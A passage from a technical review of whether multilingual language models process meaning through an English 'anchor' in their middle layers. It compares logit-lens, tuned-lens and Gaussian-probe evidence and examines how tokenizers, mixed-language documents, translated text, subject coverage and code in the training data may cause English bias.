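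In the second, they used activation patching. They took the state for a concept from a Hindi prompt, in native or romanized script, and inserted it into a prompt for translating a different word from Malayalam to Italian. The model's probabilities for the inserted concept in Italian were nearly identical for both scripts, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01. Gemma-2 apparently reached much the same concept from quite different input tokens, which suggests that the tokenizer matters less for the concept itself than for the steps before and after it.

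### How split words affect what a model learns

Harrasse and colleagues provide the best evidence on those earlier steps. Their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though its training data was balanced. In their 12-layer models, the layers up to layer 3 reassembled those words instead of processing their meaning.

Equal data doesn't produce equal vocabulary because such a tokenizer starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Three of the five languages in its training data (English, German and French) use the Latin alphabet. Suppose a Latin letter pair makes up 1% of pairs in each of those three, and an Arabic pair makes up 2% of pairs in Arabic. With equal amounts of text, the Latin pair outnumbers the Arabic pair 3 to 2, so the tokenizer merges it first. Arabic also attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns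 to its words, so its text contains more distinct forms, each of them rarer.

When the tokenizer kept a word whole, even the first layer sometimes linked it to words with the same meaning in other languages. Words that the tokenizer split had weaker connections to the most important groups of features. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that their tokenizer remained biased towards English, and that this partly explains why the models did worse in other languages.

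This effect changes what the model computes, but that doesn't yet mean it changes the anchor. In the model trained without English, layers 5 and 6 had the most multilingual features, so an Arabic word assembled by layer 3 could still reach the shared space in time. A network with 32 or 80 layers has even more room to assemble words first. Fine-tuning on one language also strengthened the features that assemble its tokens, so further training can apparently repair some of the damage without changing the vocabulary.

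Wendler and colleagues made a stronger claim, that a shortage of tokens "forces latents through an English-biased semantic space". Their evidence was the repetition task, where Chinese showed no English-first phase and all the Chinese test words had their own tokens. Their Estonian test is evidence against this. Almost none of the Estonian words had their own token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the intermediate layers when the model copied words.

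The scoring might explain the Estonian result, because Estonian uses Latin letters and its words can begin with many short tokens that also begin other words. A comparison within one language would be more convincing, such as between the 15 Russian words that have their own token and the 100 that do not. If having a whole-word token reduces the English phase, that phase should be weaker for the 15 words, although they are probably also more frequent.

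### Why Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp can't settle the matter

The effects of the tokenizer and the training data are especially hard to separate in the three models that Zhong and colleagues compared. The shares below cover all of each model's training, so Swallow's shares include Llama-2's original training.

| Model | Vocabulary | Japanese share of training tokens | Middle layers when the answer is Japanese |
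|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 32,000 | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow | 43,176 | about 4% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp v2.0 | 96,867 | about 50% | mainly Japanese |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so vocabulary size predicts the last column as well as the amount of Japanese text does. Vocabulary size is only a rough guide to how well a tokenizer covers Japanese, since a large vocabulary could consist mostly of English words or code.

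The scoring method adds to the problem because multiplying token probabilities penalizes the model with the fewest Japanese tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose a Japanese word is a single token in LLM-jp and has a probability of 0.3 at some layer. If Llama-2 needs six bytes for the same word and gives the first a probability of 0.3 and the other five 0.5 each, its score is 0.3 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.009. On a graph, this would be indistinguishable from no Japanese at all. The real penalty is probably smaller where later bytes are easy to predict, but the published curves don't show how much smaller.

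Zhong and colleagues used Swallow to study how hidden states shift from English to Japanese, because Llama-2 breaks so many Japanese characters into bytes. That was sensible, but it means they did not run the same experiment on Llama-2.

Swallow's developers changed the vocabulary and the training data together. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a copy of Llama-2 on the same Japanese text but keep its original 32,000-token vocabulary. If its middle layers looked like Swallow's, the new text would be enough to explain the second anchor. If they still looked like Llama-2's, the added tokens would be necessary. Researchers would have to score both models by the probability of a word's first token as well as by the product of all its token probabilities, because the product's length penalty alone could make the middle layers look like Llama-2's.

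### Replacing the vocabulary or doing without one

The most direct way to test the tokenizer's effect would be to train the same network on the same text with two different tokenizers and compare the latent languages. Harrasse and colleagues instead held the tokenizer's language mixture fixed and varied the training data, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare tokenization strategies.

*One Byte, One Token* comes closer to testing the tokenizer's effect. Zhang, Tong and colleagues cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model from Alibaba, from 248,320 entries to 384: the 256 possible bytes and some special symbols. They left all other weights unchanged, then trained the model further. Before that training, the model predicted text badly in every language. Its predictions in English recovered to their original level within 100 steps, while those in Chinese took almost the entire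 training run, which used 7 gigabytes of text.

The researchers tested the model on 12 English technical terms, such as "gradient descent" and "hash table". At the end of the first training stage, it couldn't translate any of them into Chinese. But it answered correctly about 11 of them when asked in English and required to answer in Chinese, and about all 12 when the question was in Chinese with the English term in brackets. Partway through the second stage, it could translate all 12. The researchers conclude that the knowledge had survived but the link between Chinese word forms and concepts had broken.

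This fits the idea of concepts that don't depend on particular tokens. It is only weak evidence that they lie closer to English, because the change of vocabulary disrupted Chinese much more. The original model almost never processed a Chinese character as separate bytes, so spelling Chinese in bytes was nearly a new skill. The test is also tiny, and the researchers used it only to guide training.

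The study doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect either, because the further training included large Chinese dictionaries and encyclopedia articles. It also doesn't report the model's latent language. The ordinary logit lens would be little help here because it would return single bytes, and "flower" and *fleur* start with the same byte. Anyone with access to both models could instead apply the original Qwen's unembedding matrix to the byte model's hidden states, which still have 5,120 numbers each. The researchers haven't released the byte model's weights, so others can't yet try this.

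Pixel language models have no text tokens. They receive text as an image and learn to fill in hidden parts of it. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 4, 8 or 16 languages, with the same amount of rendered text for each language. They tested whether a sentence's hidden state was closer to that of its translation than to that of a sentence with a different meaning. In the models with 86 million parameters, this was true more often in deeper layers, and most often in the last.

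A shared space can therefore form without a tokenizer or a dominant language, but script still mattered. When Kesen and colleagues added four languages to the original English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian, the original four became less well aligned in the last layer. The loss was larger when the new languages brought new scripts than when they used the Latin alphabet. So some of what looks like a tokenizer effect in other models could be an effect of the writing system.

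These experiments can't show whether the pixel models have an anchor language. The logit lens needs an unembedding matrix with a row for each token, and a model that predicts pieces of an image has none. A measurement that compares hidden states with those of known languages could be applied to pixel models, and it would avoid all the scoring problems caused by splitting words.

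## Whether different measurements find the same anchor

Representation-based probes, which compare hidden states with those of known languages, have usually found less English in ordinary language models than the logit lens has. Either English is less central to these models than the logit lens results suggest, or the two kinds of probe measure different things.

### What the logit lens leaves out

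A model reaches its prediction by adding up the contributions of all its layers. If *h* is the hidden state after layer *j*, and f_(j+1) to f_L are what the remaining layers add, then

final scores = W_U · norm(h + f_(j+1) + … + f_L)

logit lens scores = W_U · norm(h)

where norm is the final normalization. The logit lens therefore treats everything the later layers add as zero. This would do little harm if those contributions averaged out to zero over many texts. But if the later layers add much the same vector to every hidden state, every reading is off by about the same amount.

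*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measures how large this error can be. The researchers averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once with the lens at an intermediate layer and once with the model's final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence at most layers. For comparison, the average final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. So the lens favours certain tokens regardless of the text. The researchers didn't sort those tokens by language, but if they are mostly English in a multilingual model, part of that model's English phase is a constant error.

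The directions along which hidden states vary most also change gradually from layer to layer, and often sharply at the last one. Training fits the unembedding matrix only to the final states, so its rows may not line up with the states in earlier layers. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, the logit lens's top token is often the one the model has just read. In those layers, a Chinese sentence would appear to have Chinese as its latent language even if the layer makes no particular prediction.

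### The tuned lens

The tuned lens translates each hidden state into the last layer's coordinates before decoding it:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(A_j h + b_j))

The vector b_j represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A_j represents the change of coordinates. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, keeping its weights fixed, and adjust A_j and b_j until the lens distribution is as close as possible to the model's final distribution. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, such as Llama-2-7B, they fit about 16.8 million numbers per layer.

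The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family the researchers tested, including BLOOM, and it was much less biased. When they removed the directions in the hidden state that mattered most to the lens, the model's own output also tended to be disproportionately affected. The tuned lens therefore seems to rely on information that the model uses.

However, it has a serious drawback for finding an anchor. Because it is trained to match the final output, it can use anything in the hidden state that predicts the output language, even when the state is closer to the words of another language. Bayazit and colleagues credit this objection to Wendler and colleagues.

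The toy model shows how this could happen. The row for "flower" is (1, −1, 0) and the row for 花 is (1, 1, 0). The third number of the hidden state is 1 when the answer must be in Chinese and 0 when it must be in English. Partway through translating *fleur* into Chinese, the state is (1, −0.5, 1). Without normalization, the logit lens scores "flower" at 1.5 and 花 at 0.5. A tuned lens can learn to add 1.5 times the third number to the second, because the later layers will have the same effect. The state becomes (1, 1, 1), so the tuned lens scores "flower" at 0 and 花 at 2.

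The tuned lens no longer shows an English phase, although the hidden state is the same. Both readings are accurate, since the state is closer to the English word but the later layers will turn it into the Chinese one. When the output is in another language, an English lead under a tuned lens is strong evidence for an English anchor, but the lack of that lead is only weak evidence against one.

### A Gaussian for each language

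Shani and Basirat avoided the output vocabulary altogether. They asked whether a hidden state from an Arabic text, for example, lies where the hidden states of English texts usually lie. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model the same 100 sentences in Arabic, Czech, English, French, Hindi, Icelandic, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish, and record one hidden state per word at every layer.
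2. At each layer, keep only the directions along which the states vary most, as many as it takes to retain 98% of the total variance.
3. Fit a Gaussian to each language's states. This is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes its spread and tilt.
4. Compute the probability that a state *h* belongs to language *T*, giving all languages the same prior: P(T | h) = N(h; μ_T, Σ_T) / Σ_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K), where N is the density of a Gaussian and the sum runs over all nine languages.
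5. Average P(T | h) over the states from all other languages. This is the dominance score of *T*.

If the models translated everything into English internally, English should have a much higher score than the other languages.

Shani and Basirat tested mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion), which both have 24 layers. The scores were close to zero in the first and last layers. In the middle layers (3 to 14 in mGPT, 5 to 18 in BLOOM), most languages, including English, scored about 0.1. Hindi scored highest, at up to 0.20 in mGPT and 0.14 in BLOOM. They couldn't explain this, but suggested that Hindi's punctuation or long token sequences might play a role. They concluded that no single language dominates and that the middle layers form a shared space.

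They take a score of 0.1 to mean that each language dominates only about 10% of the words in other languages. But if the nine Gaussians coincided exactly, every language would get a probability of 1/9, or 0.11, for every state. The scores are therefore close to what complete overlap would produce. The nine probabilities for each state add up to 1, so it is possible to work out how much an average state gives its own language. At layer 10 of BLOOM, the nine dominance scores add up to 0.90, which leaves

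1 − (8 × 0.90) / 9 = 0.20

for a state's own language. The same calculation for layer 5 of mGPT gives 0.13.

These low probabilities are hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they assigned each word to its most probable language, the assignment was correct for 41% to 84% of BLOOM's words, depending on the language. The errors don't suggest an English anchor either, since at most 2.6% of the words in any other language were assigned to English, while up to 35% were assigned to Hindi.

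Shani and Basirat's results are compatible with the training-share claim, although their paper presents them as evidence against an implicit translation into the dominant language. Neither model is a good test for such translation, because BLOOM's training data is relatively balanced and English and Russian are both prominent in mGPT's.

A model with a strong English anchor could also produce the same scores. Suppose French, Chinese and English texts about flowers all lead to the English-anchored state (1, −0.5, 0) from the toy model. The three Gaussians then coincide, so each language gets a probability of one third, even though the state is near English words. If French texts also change the third number slightly, the probe identifies French, although the state is still near English words.

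### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian probe to the same hidden states. Their 12 models include GPT-2, Llama-2, OLMo-2, Aya-23, Llama-3.1, EuroLLM and Apertus, some in both original and instruction-tuned versions. They used sentences in up to 27 languages, as well as 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English. They took the hidden states from five positions starting at the middle of each text.

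Ordinary text has no single correct next word, so they couldn't compare translations as in their word-completion test. For the two lenses, they instead generated short continuations from an intermediate layer and used a language identification program to label the language of each one. They fitted the tuned lens on web text in all 27 languages. For the Gaussian probe, they used up to 100 texts per language and the same 98% threshold as Shani and Basirat, but ignored correlations between the directions.

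They compared the resulting probabilities with four measures:

- Entropy shows how evenly the probability is divided among languages.
- Dominance is the probability of the leading language. (This is not the dominance score of Shani and Basirat.)
- The pivot rate is the fraction of texts whose leading language is not the language of the text.
- Agreement is the fraction of cases in which two probes have the same leading language.

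Suppose the logit lens gives a Turkish question 0.5 for English, 0.3 for Turkish and 0.2 for French, while the Gaussian probe gives it 0.2 for English, 0.7 for Turkish and 0.1 for French. Dominance is 0.5 for the lens and 0.7 for the probe. The question counts as a pivot to English under the lens but not under the probe, so the two measurements disagree.

On the exam questions, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the Gaussian probe did, especially between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the lens still gave English high probability but the Gaussian probe already favoured the language of the question. The logit lens also gave English more weight here than in the word-completion test. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that English words remain accessible when the measurement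 isn't limited to known translations. The labelling program may also contribute, if it mislabels garbled Latin-letter text as English.

The tuned lens shifted probability from English to the language of the question, which brought its results closer to the Gaussian probe's. This doesn't confirm the Gaussian result, because the Gaussian probe could be detecting the language of the input and the tuned lens the language of the output. The two are normally the same here, since a question in Turkish normally continues in Turkish. Translation between two languages other than English would show which language each method detects, but Bayazit and colleagues didn't apply the Gaussian probe to their translation prompts.

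The models also differed in how the Gaussian probe's results changed from layer to layer. The table shows accuracy on INCLUDE, the set of exam questions used to rank the models by multilinguality.

| Model | Accuracy | Dominance under the Gaussian probe | Pivots under the Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | drops near the start, recovers from the middle | to English and other languages |
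| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | high in nearly every layer | few confident ones |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | drops near the start, recovers from the middle | a temporary rise towards English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | low until the late layers | almost all to languages other than English |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that multilinguality alone doesn't determine the pattern, because Llama-2 and Aya-23 resemble each other more than either resembles OLMo-2, which ranks between them in multilinguality. The subject of the questions made little difference. Adding candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected when the same probability is divided among more options.

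If the training-share claim is right, OLMo-2 should have a strong English anchor, because its training was centred on English, like Llama-2's. But the Gaussian probe finds that its representations of different languages stay separate through nearly all the layers. Either OLMo-2 has no English anchor, or a Gaussian probe can't detect one when the representations keep clear traces of each text's language. The logit lens results favour the second explanation, because they show an English bias in OLMo-2.

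### Confident disagreement during training

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten checkpoints each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, spanning about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. This time they counted a pivot only if a language other than the text's own had a probability of at least 0.6.

Such pivots were rare in OLMo-2 under the Gaussian probe. Under the logit lens, they were moderately common and slowly became more common during training. This is evidence against the idea that English becomes less prominent in the middle layers as a model improves, but it is weak because the count includes pivots to any language, and because a model trained mainly on English may not become much more multilingual.

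In Apertus, the results of both probes changed abruptly between about 20% and 40% of the way through training, or roughly 0.8 to 1.6 trillion tokens. After that, the leading language in the last quarter of the layers had a probability of about 0.9 under each probe. If the language mixture was constant over that period, the growing amount of training text could explain the timing, but each language's share of the text alone couldn't.

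But the two probes seldom had the same leading language at any point in training. Agreement was lowest in Apertus, even though on the exam questions both probes gave English little probability in that model's late layers and the question's own language a lot. These averages may hide individual differences, since the Gaussian probe sometimes gave a third language more probability than the language of the question.

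### How the Gaussian measure can fail

Shani and Basirat's dominance score and Bayazit and colleagues' probe both discard the directions with little variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) show in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* that this can remove information the measurement needs. They compared four measures of sharing between languages on 21 models from five families, using 1,012 sentences in ten languages.

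One of the four is a Gaussian measure that Shani and Basirat used alongside their dominance score. It is the fraction of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. Another is interlingual local overlap, which uses the full hidden state. For every token, it finds the five tokens with the most similar hidden states, and then combines two numbers for each language:

- the fraction of its tokens that have at least three other languages among their five neighbours
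- the fraction of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens

The score for a language is the harmonic mean of the two, and the score for a layer is the average over languages. These are the highest values across the layers of five models, with the number of directions that make up 98% of the variance:

| Model | Gaussian measure | Neighbourhood overlap | Directions kept |
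|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3,477 of 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1,702 of 2,048 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 2 of 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 of 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 2 of 2,048 |

XGLM was trained on 30 languages, while OPT was trained mostly on English. The two models have the same Gaussian score, but XGLM's neighbourhood overlap is close to BLOOM's. XGLM's Gaussian score of 0.03 means that 97% of its tokens still fit their own language best. If every language appears among the neighbours of every other, an overlap of 0.44 means that about 28% of tokens have at least three other languages among their five nearest neighbours.

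Both can be true at once because XGLM's variance is spread over about 1,700 directions. For illustration, take two languages whose centres differ by only 0.1 standard deviations in each of 1,700 independent directions. Over all directions, the centres are

0.1 × √1,700 = 4.1

standard deviations apart, so Gaussians would misclassify only about 2% of tokens. But two random tokens are typically √(2 × 1,700) = 58.3 standard deviations apart if they belong to the same language and 58.5 if they don't. A token's neighbours therefore depend very little on its language. A low Gaussian score shows that the languages can still be told apart, which doesn't rule out a shared space.

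The opposite failure happens when almost all the variance lies in a few directions. At the layers where BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 score highest on the Gaussian measure, two directions hold 98% of the variance. Holmström and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the language from those two directions, and its accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten languages. Its accuracy was 96–99% when it used the discarded directions instead. Random guessing would assign 90% of tokens to the wrong language, which nearly matches the Gaussian scores of Qwen3-8B (0.90) and SmolLM3-3B (0.89). Scores that look like extensive sharing may therefore show only that the measure no longer distinguishes languages.

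To see which measure is more useful, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. Neighbourhood overlap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the results, compared with 0.52 for the Gaussian measure. This supports overlap as a measure of sharing, although the 21 models come from five families and so are not all independent. But overlap counts how many languages are mixed, not which one is at the centre, so it can't identify an anchor.

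The findings weaken Shani and Basirat's conclusion about BLOOM. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version they tested, Holmström and colleagues also found that two directions held 98% of the variance at layer 11. That layer is in the middle of the range where the dominance scores were near 1/9, roughly the score one would expect if those directions hardly distinguish the nine languages. The dominance score differs from the fraction of misassigned tokens, but both use the same reduced states.

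Bayazit and colleagues' Gaussian probe could have the same problem. The two studies have no models in common, so it isn't known how many directions their probe kept. In the later layers it often identified the language of the text correctly, so it must have kept some information about language there. But the early drop in dominance in Llama-2 and Aya-23 could mean either that languages mix or that the probe discarded what distinguishes them.

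Keeping all the directions of the hidden state wouldn't solve the problem. When Holmström and colleagues gave their classifier the full hidden state, it identified the input language at least 96% of the time at every layer of every model. A perfect probe would nearly always return the input language, so it could never find an anchor.

### Which comparisons survive a change of probe

Researchers have repeated few of the model comparisons behind the training-share claim with a representation-based probe.

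| Comparison | Decoding-based probes | Representation-based evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 against Apertus | more English in Llama-2 | pivots to English in Llama-2, hardly any in Apertus |
| Aya-23 | English leads, with other languages beside it | a temporary rise in pivots to English |
| BLOOM | no clear leading language | English doesn't dominate, translations lie close together |
| Llama-3.1 | strong English | mostly the language of the text |
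| OLMo-2 | biased towards English | languages stay apart |
| Baichuan-2 against Llama-2 | more Chinese in Baichuan-2 | none |
| LLM-jp and Swallow against Llama-2 | more Japanese in both | none |

The difference between Llama-2 and Apertus is the most useful result that holds under both kinds of probe, because English has a much larger share of Llama-2's training data and is also more prominent in that model. But this is only one pair of models, and OLMo-2 shows that a model trained mainly on English doesn't always pivot to English under a Gaussian probe.

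The finding that BLOOM has no anchor also holds across both probes, but each has a known fault on this model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if either worked well. The evidence that BLOOM has a shared space is stronger, and it now includes neighbourhood overlap, which doesn't discard any directions.

Decoding is the only evidence for the reversal in Baichuan-2, the changing anchor in LLM-jp and the second anchor in Swallow. It is also the only evidence for the order of Gemma-2, Mixtral, Llama-3.1 and Aya-23 by how often English words appear in their intermediate layers. These results may be right, but a shift in the unembedding matrix or a constant bias in the lens could produce some of them. A tuned lens would be a demanding check because it pulls the decoded words towards the output language. If it still decoded more Chinese than English from Baichuan-2's middle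 layers for English text, that pull couldn't explain the result.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for deciding which probe is right. Interventions can partly substitute for one. If a probe finds an English component in a model's hidden states for a French text, researchers can remove that component and check whether the French output gets worse. A decline would show that the model uses the component, regardless of which probe found it, but not that English is the anchor.

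## Causes of English bias other than its share of the tokens

English may have advantages that token counts don't capture. The tokenizer may suit English better, English text may cover more subjects, and developers may add English examples late in training. English words also appear in pages counted as Chinese or Hindi.

To test whether something other than training share causes English bias, researchers have to keep every language's share fixed, vary the suspected cause, and measure the latent language. Several groups have done the first two, but most then measured translation quality or prediction error instead.

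### English words in other languages' pages

Suppose a Chinese article about software mentions Microsoft by its English name. What the model learned about Microsoft from English text helps it predict the Chinese words that follow, so hidden states that work in both languages improve its predictions. If the foreign words in Chinese, Hindi and Russian pages are mostly English, each of these languages has a direct link to English and few links to the others. Counting whole documents by language misses these links because the entire software article is counted as Chinese.

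Two older studies showed that mixed text is common. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that collections of supposedly English text each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. They read 200 non-English lines from each collection, and every translation they found paired English with another language, as would be expected in English collections.

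In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and found that about 1.4% of the documents or fragments mixed English with another language. They only looked for mixtures that included English, so their count can't show that English is the language most often mixed with others. They also found that languages with more monolingual text had more text mixed with English (a correlation of 0.94 across 44 languages). Because a language's links to English and its own share rise together in ordinary web data, separating their effects takes an experiment.

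In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a Chinese and an English collection of educational web pages. About 51% of the Chinese documents contained some English, while only 0.4% of the English documents contained Chinese. In the Chinese documents, English terms such as "Microsoft" and "CAR-T" (a cancer therapy) more often replaced a Chinese term than appeared next to one. For such terms, an English token in the middle layers may simply be the word that Chinese writers use.

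They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion English and 600 million Chinese tokens. In one model's training data, they replaced every mixed document with an unmixed one. For a control model, they replaced the same number of unmixed documents with other unmixed ones. The alignment score measures how well the hidden states of Chinese sentences match those of their English translations.

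| Training data | Perplexity in Chinese | Alignment with English | Accuracy on Chinese tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2 | 0.66 | 36.9% |
| Control | 40.5 | 0.66 | 37.9% |
| No mixed documents | 66.0 | 0.43 | 32.8% |

English had 100 times as many tokens as Chinese in all three cases, so its share of the tokens can't explain the drop in alignment. Subject matter might explain some of it. Chinese pages that contain English are probably more often about science and technology, so removing them also removes text on those subjects.

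Wang and colleagues also used language models to insert Chinese words and sentences into English documents. For comparison, they put the same number of Chinese tokens in separate documents. The inserted text consistently led to better results on the Chinese tests, and 100 million inserted tokens did at least as well as 2 billion in separate documents. The placement of a language's tokens can therefore matter much more than their number.

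None of this shows that links decide the anchor, because alignment between languages is symmetrical. A direct test would need at least three languages with equal shares of the training data, for example English, French and Chinese. One model would be trained on Chinese pages that contain English words, and another on Chinese pages that contain the same number of French words. If the logit lens returned English for Chinese text in the first model and French in the second, links would be a cause separate from token share.

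### Translated text

Documents that contain both a text and its translation link languages more explicitly. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on data that was half English and half French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the documents contained both languages. Removing these documents lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Restoring only the documents with translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised the score to 20.2. Restoring only the documents that mix languages without translating, which were about five times as common, raised it to 12.4.

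For each sentence, Shao and colleagues also found the nearest hidden state among sentences in the other language, and they did the same for single words. The table shows how often that state belonged to the correct translation.

| Layer | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, no mixed documents | Words, all documents | Words, no mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
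| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

The models match sentences across languages almost as well without mixed documents, so a shared space doesn't depend on those documents. Word matching declines much more, and the logit lens tests for an anchor mostly look at words. If *fleur* is no longer near "flower", the lens is less likely to return "flower" for French text. Removing translations could therefore weaken latent English, but it should also weaken latent French in English text.

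Removing translation pairs from the training data may have a smaller effect on large models. When Briakou and colleagues removed them for a model with 1 billion parameters, translation into English fell by 7.4 BLEU for languages with a lot of text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the loss was about 2 to 3 BLEU in several conditions.

Translated text gives English a special position only if English is the partner of many languages, because a single pair of sentences links both languages equally. If ten languages each have 1,000 documents paired with English translations, English appears in 10,000 pairs and each of the other languages in 1,000. The models that Shao and colleagues trained can't show this effect because each has only two languages.

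Nguyen and colleagues measured latent language while developing OpenSeal by applying the logit lens to Chinese fill-in-the-gap prompts. They compared a version trained only on sentence pairs with one trained on ordinary multilingual text. English was generally more probable in the version trained on pairs, especially in layers 30 and 31, and Chinese overtook it only in the later stages of training.

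This would be expected if links to English strengthen an English anchor. However, one side of each sentence pair is English, so the two versions also differed in English's share unless the ordinary multilingual text contained about as much English.

A better test would add translated sentence pairs centered on a language other than English. The set-up in *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) would suit this, because English makes up half of the training data and eight other languages make up 6.25% each. Researchers could add pairs that match Spanish sentences with translations in the other seven languages, then remove an equal amount of ordinary Spanish text to keep the amount of Spanish constant. If Spanish then became more visible in the middle layers than the other seven, the added pairs would be the reason. The existing model was trained without deliberate translations, but its data contains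 a few by accident.

Machine translation could favour English in a way that language shares don't show. If a developer translates English articles into Swahili for training, the result counts as Swahili but keeps the subjects of the English originals and probably some of their phrasing. A model could then learn to represent Swahili words in nearly the same way as their English equivalents. Researchers could test this conjecture by training three models with the same language shares, where the Swahili text is native in the first, translated from English in the second and translated from Arabic in the third.

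### Subject coverage and text quality

English could also be the anchor because the model meets most subjects mainly in English. Two languages can have equal shares overall and very unequal shares of a particular subject. Suppose English and Japanese have 100 billion tokens each, spread over ten subjects:

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two subjects | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Each of the other eight | 10 billion | 5 billion |
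| Total | 100 billion | 100 billion |

English has twice as much text as Japanese on eight of the ten subjects. If a language's share of the text matters separately for each concept, a test that averages over many words would show an English bias even in a model trained on equal total amounts of English and Japanese.

Takase and Honda found some indirect evidence that subjects matter. They compared Japanese and multilingual models, and found that scores on mathematics and general knowledge questions in Japanese rose with the total computation used in training. Scores on Japanese culture rose with the computation used on Japanese text. This last relationship is loose, explaining 57% of the variation in culture scores, but the results suggest that models learn about Japanese culture mostly from Japanese text and can learn mathematics from text in any language.

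If the same applies to the anchor, English should be weaker for Japanese festivals and dishes than for enzymes. Testing this within one model would keep the language mixture fixed. LLM-jp would be suitable because its training data is public. Researchers could count how often each concept appears in English and in Japanese, then check whether the lens probability of the English word follows those counts.

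The effect of text quality is harder to separate from the effect of coverage. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English helps other languages because English text is more diverse, more standardized and broader in its subjects, but they don't test this. One of their experiments kept English at 40% of the data and varied the rest. Some models saw the other languages in their natural proportions, while others gave the smaller languages extra weight, which meant more noisy text. As the number of languages rose from 25 to 400, the error on non-English text stayed stable with natural proportions and rose by up to about 0.1 with the extra weight.

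English benchmark scores were also about 7 points lower in the second case, although the amount of English was the same. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to there being less German, French and other text related to English. But with 25 languages, both kinds of model predicted English text equally well, so it isn't clear what the benchmark gap reflects. The experiment shows that English's share doesn't fully determine how a model performs in English, but the effect of quality on the anchor remains a conjecture.

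Researchers could use the two copies of English from Schäfer and colleagues to test whether subject coverage causes the bias. Both copies would have the same grammar and number of tokens, but one would cover every subject and the other only half. If the broader copy's tokens led in the middle layers, coverage would therefore be the cause. To test quality instead, researchers could keep the subjects the same and add errors to one copy.

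### Program code

Programming languages use English words such as "return", "while" and "print", and programmers often give their variables English names. Training on code could therefore expose a model to more English, and it might also link English words to logical operations that other languages express only in prose.

English words in code add more to English's share when a corpus contains more code. If a quarter of code tokens are English words, English's share of Llama-2's training data would rise only from 89.7% to 91.8%, even if all of the "unknown" data (8.38% of the total) were code. The effect would be larger in the corpus that *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* describes, which has almost as much code as English. Counting a quarter of that code as English would give the corpus 1.65 times as many English tokens as Chinese, instead of 1.34 times.

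English words in code may contribute to English bias beyond the extra tokens they add, but this is only a conjecture. Bayazit and colleagues left code and mathematics out of their comparison of probes, so their results don't test it. One test would be to train two models on equal amounts of English and Chinese prose and the same programs, but replace every English word in one model's programs with a meaningless string. If English were weaker in that model's middle layers than in the other's when processing Chinese prose, the English words in code would be part of the cause of the bias.

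### English or Russian as the connecting language

If English had some special quality that made it a good centre for other languages, it should help them more than another language with the same share of the tokens does. Foroutan and colleagues tested this with models of 1.1 billion parameters. They trained the models on a group of mostly Slavic languages that also included Mongolian, and on a group of languages written in Cyrillic, such as Ukrainian, Kazakh and Tajik. Each mixture also contained a large amount of English, Russian, or both in equal parts. They call English and Russian pivot languages, meaning languages with a lot of text that help a model learn the others.

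English and Russian were about equally useful at shares of up to 50%, judging by how well the models predicted the other languages. At shares of 60% or more, which left little text for those languages, Russian was slightly better. An equal mix of English and Russian gave the lowest error overall.

So English doesn't help these languages more than a related language does. This counts against a large built-in advantage for English, though it doesn't rule out a moderate one. It also agrees with the results from the small models, in which French helped English as much as English helped French. Russian is close to the Slavic languages and shares a script with the second group, so similarity could have made up for poorer text. Foroutan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which breadth favours English when the other languages have enough text of their own, and similarity favours Russian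 when they don't.

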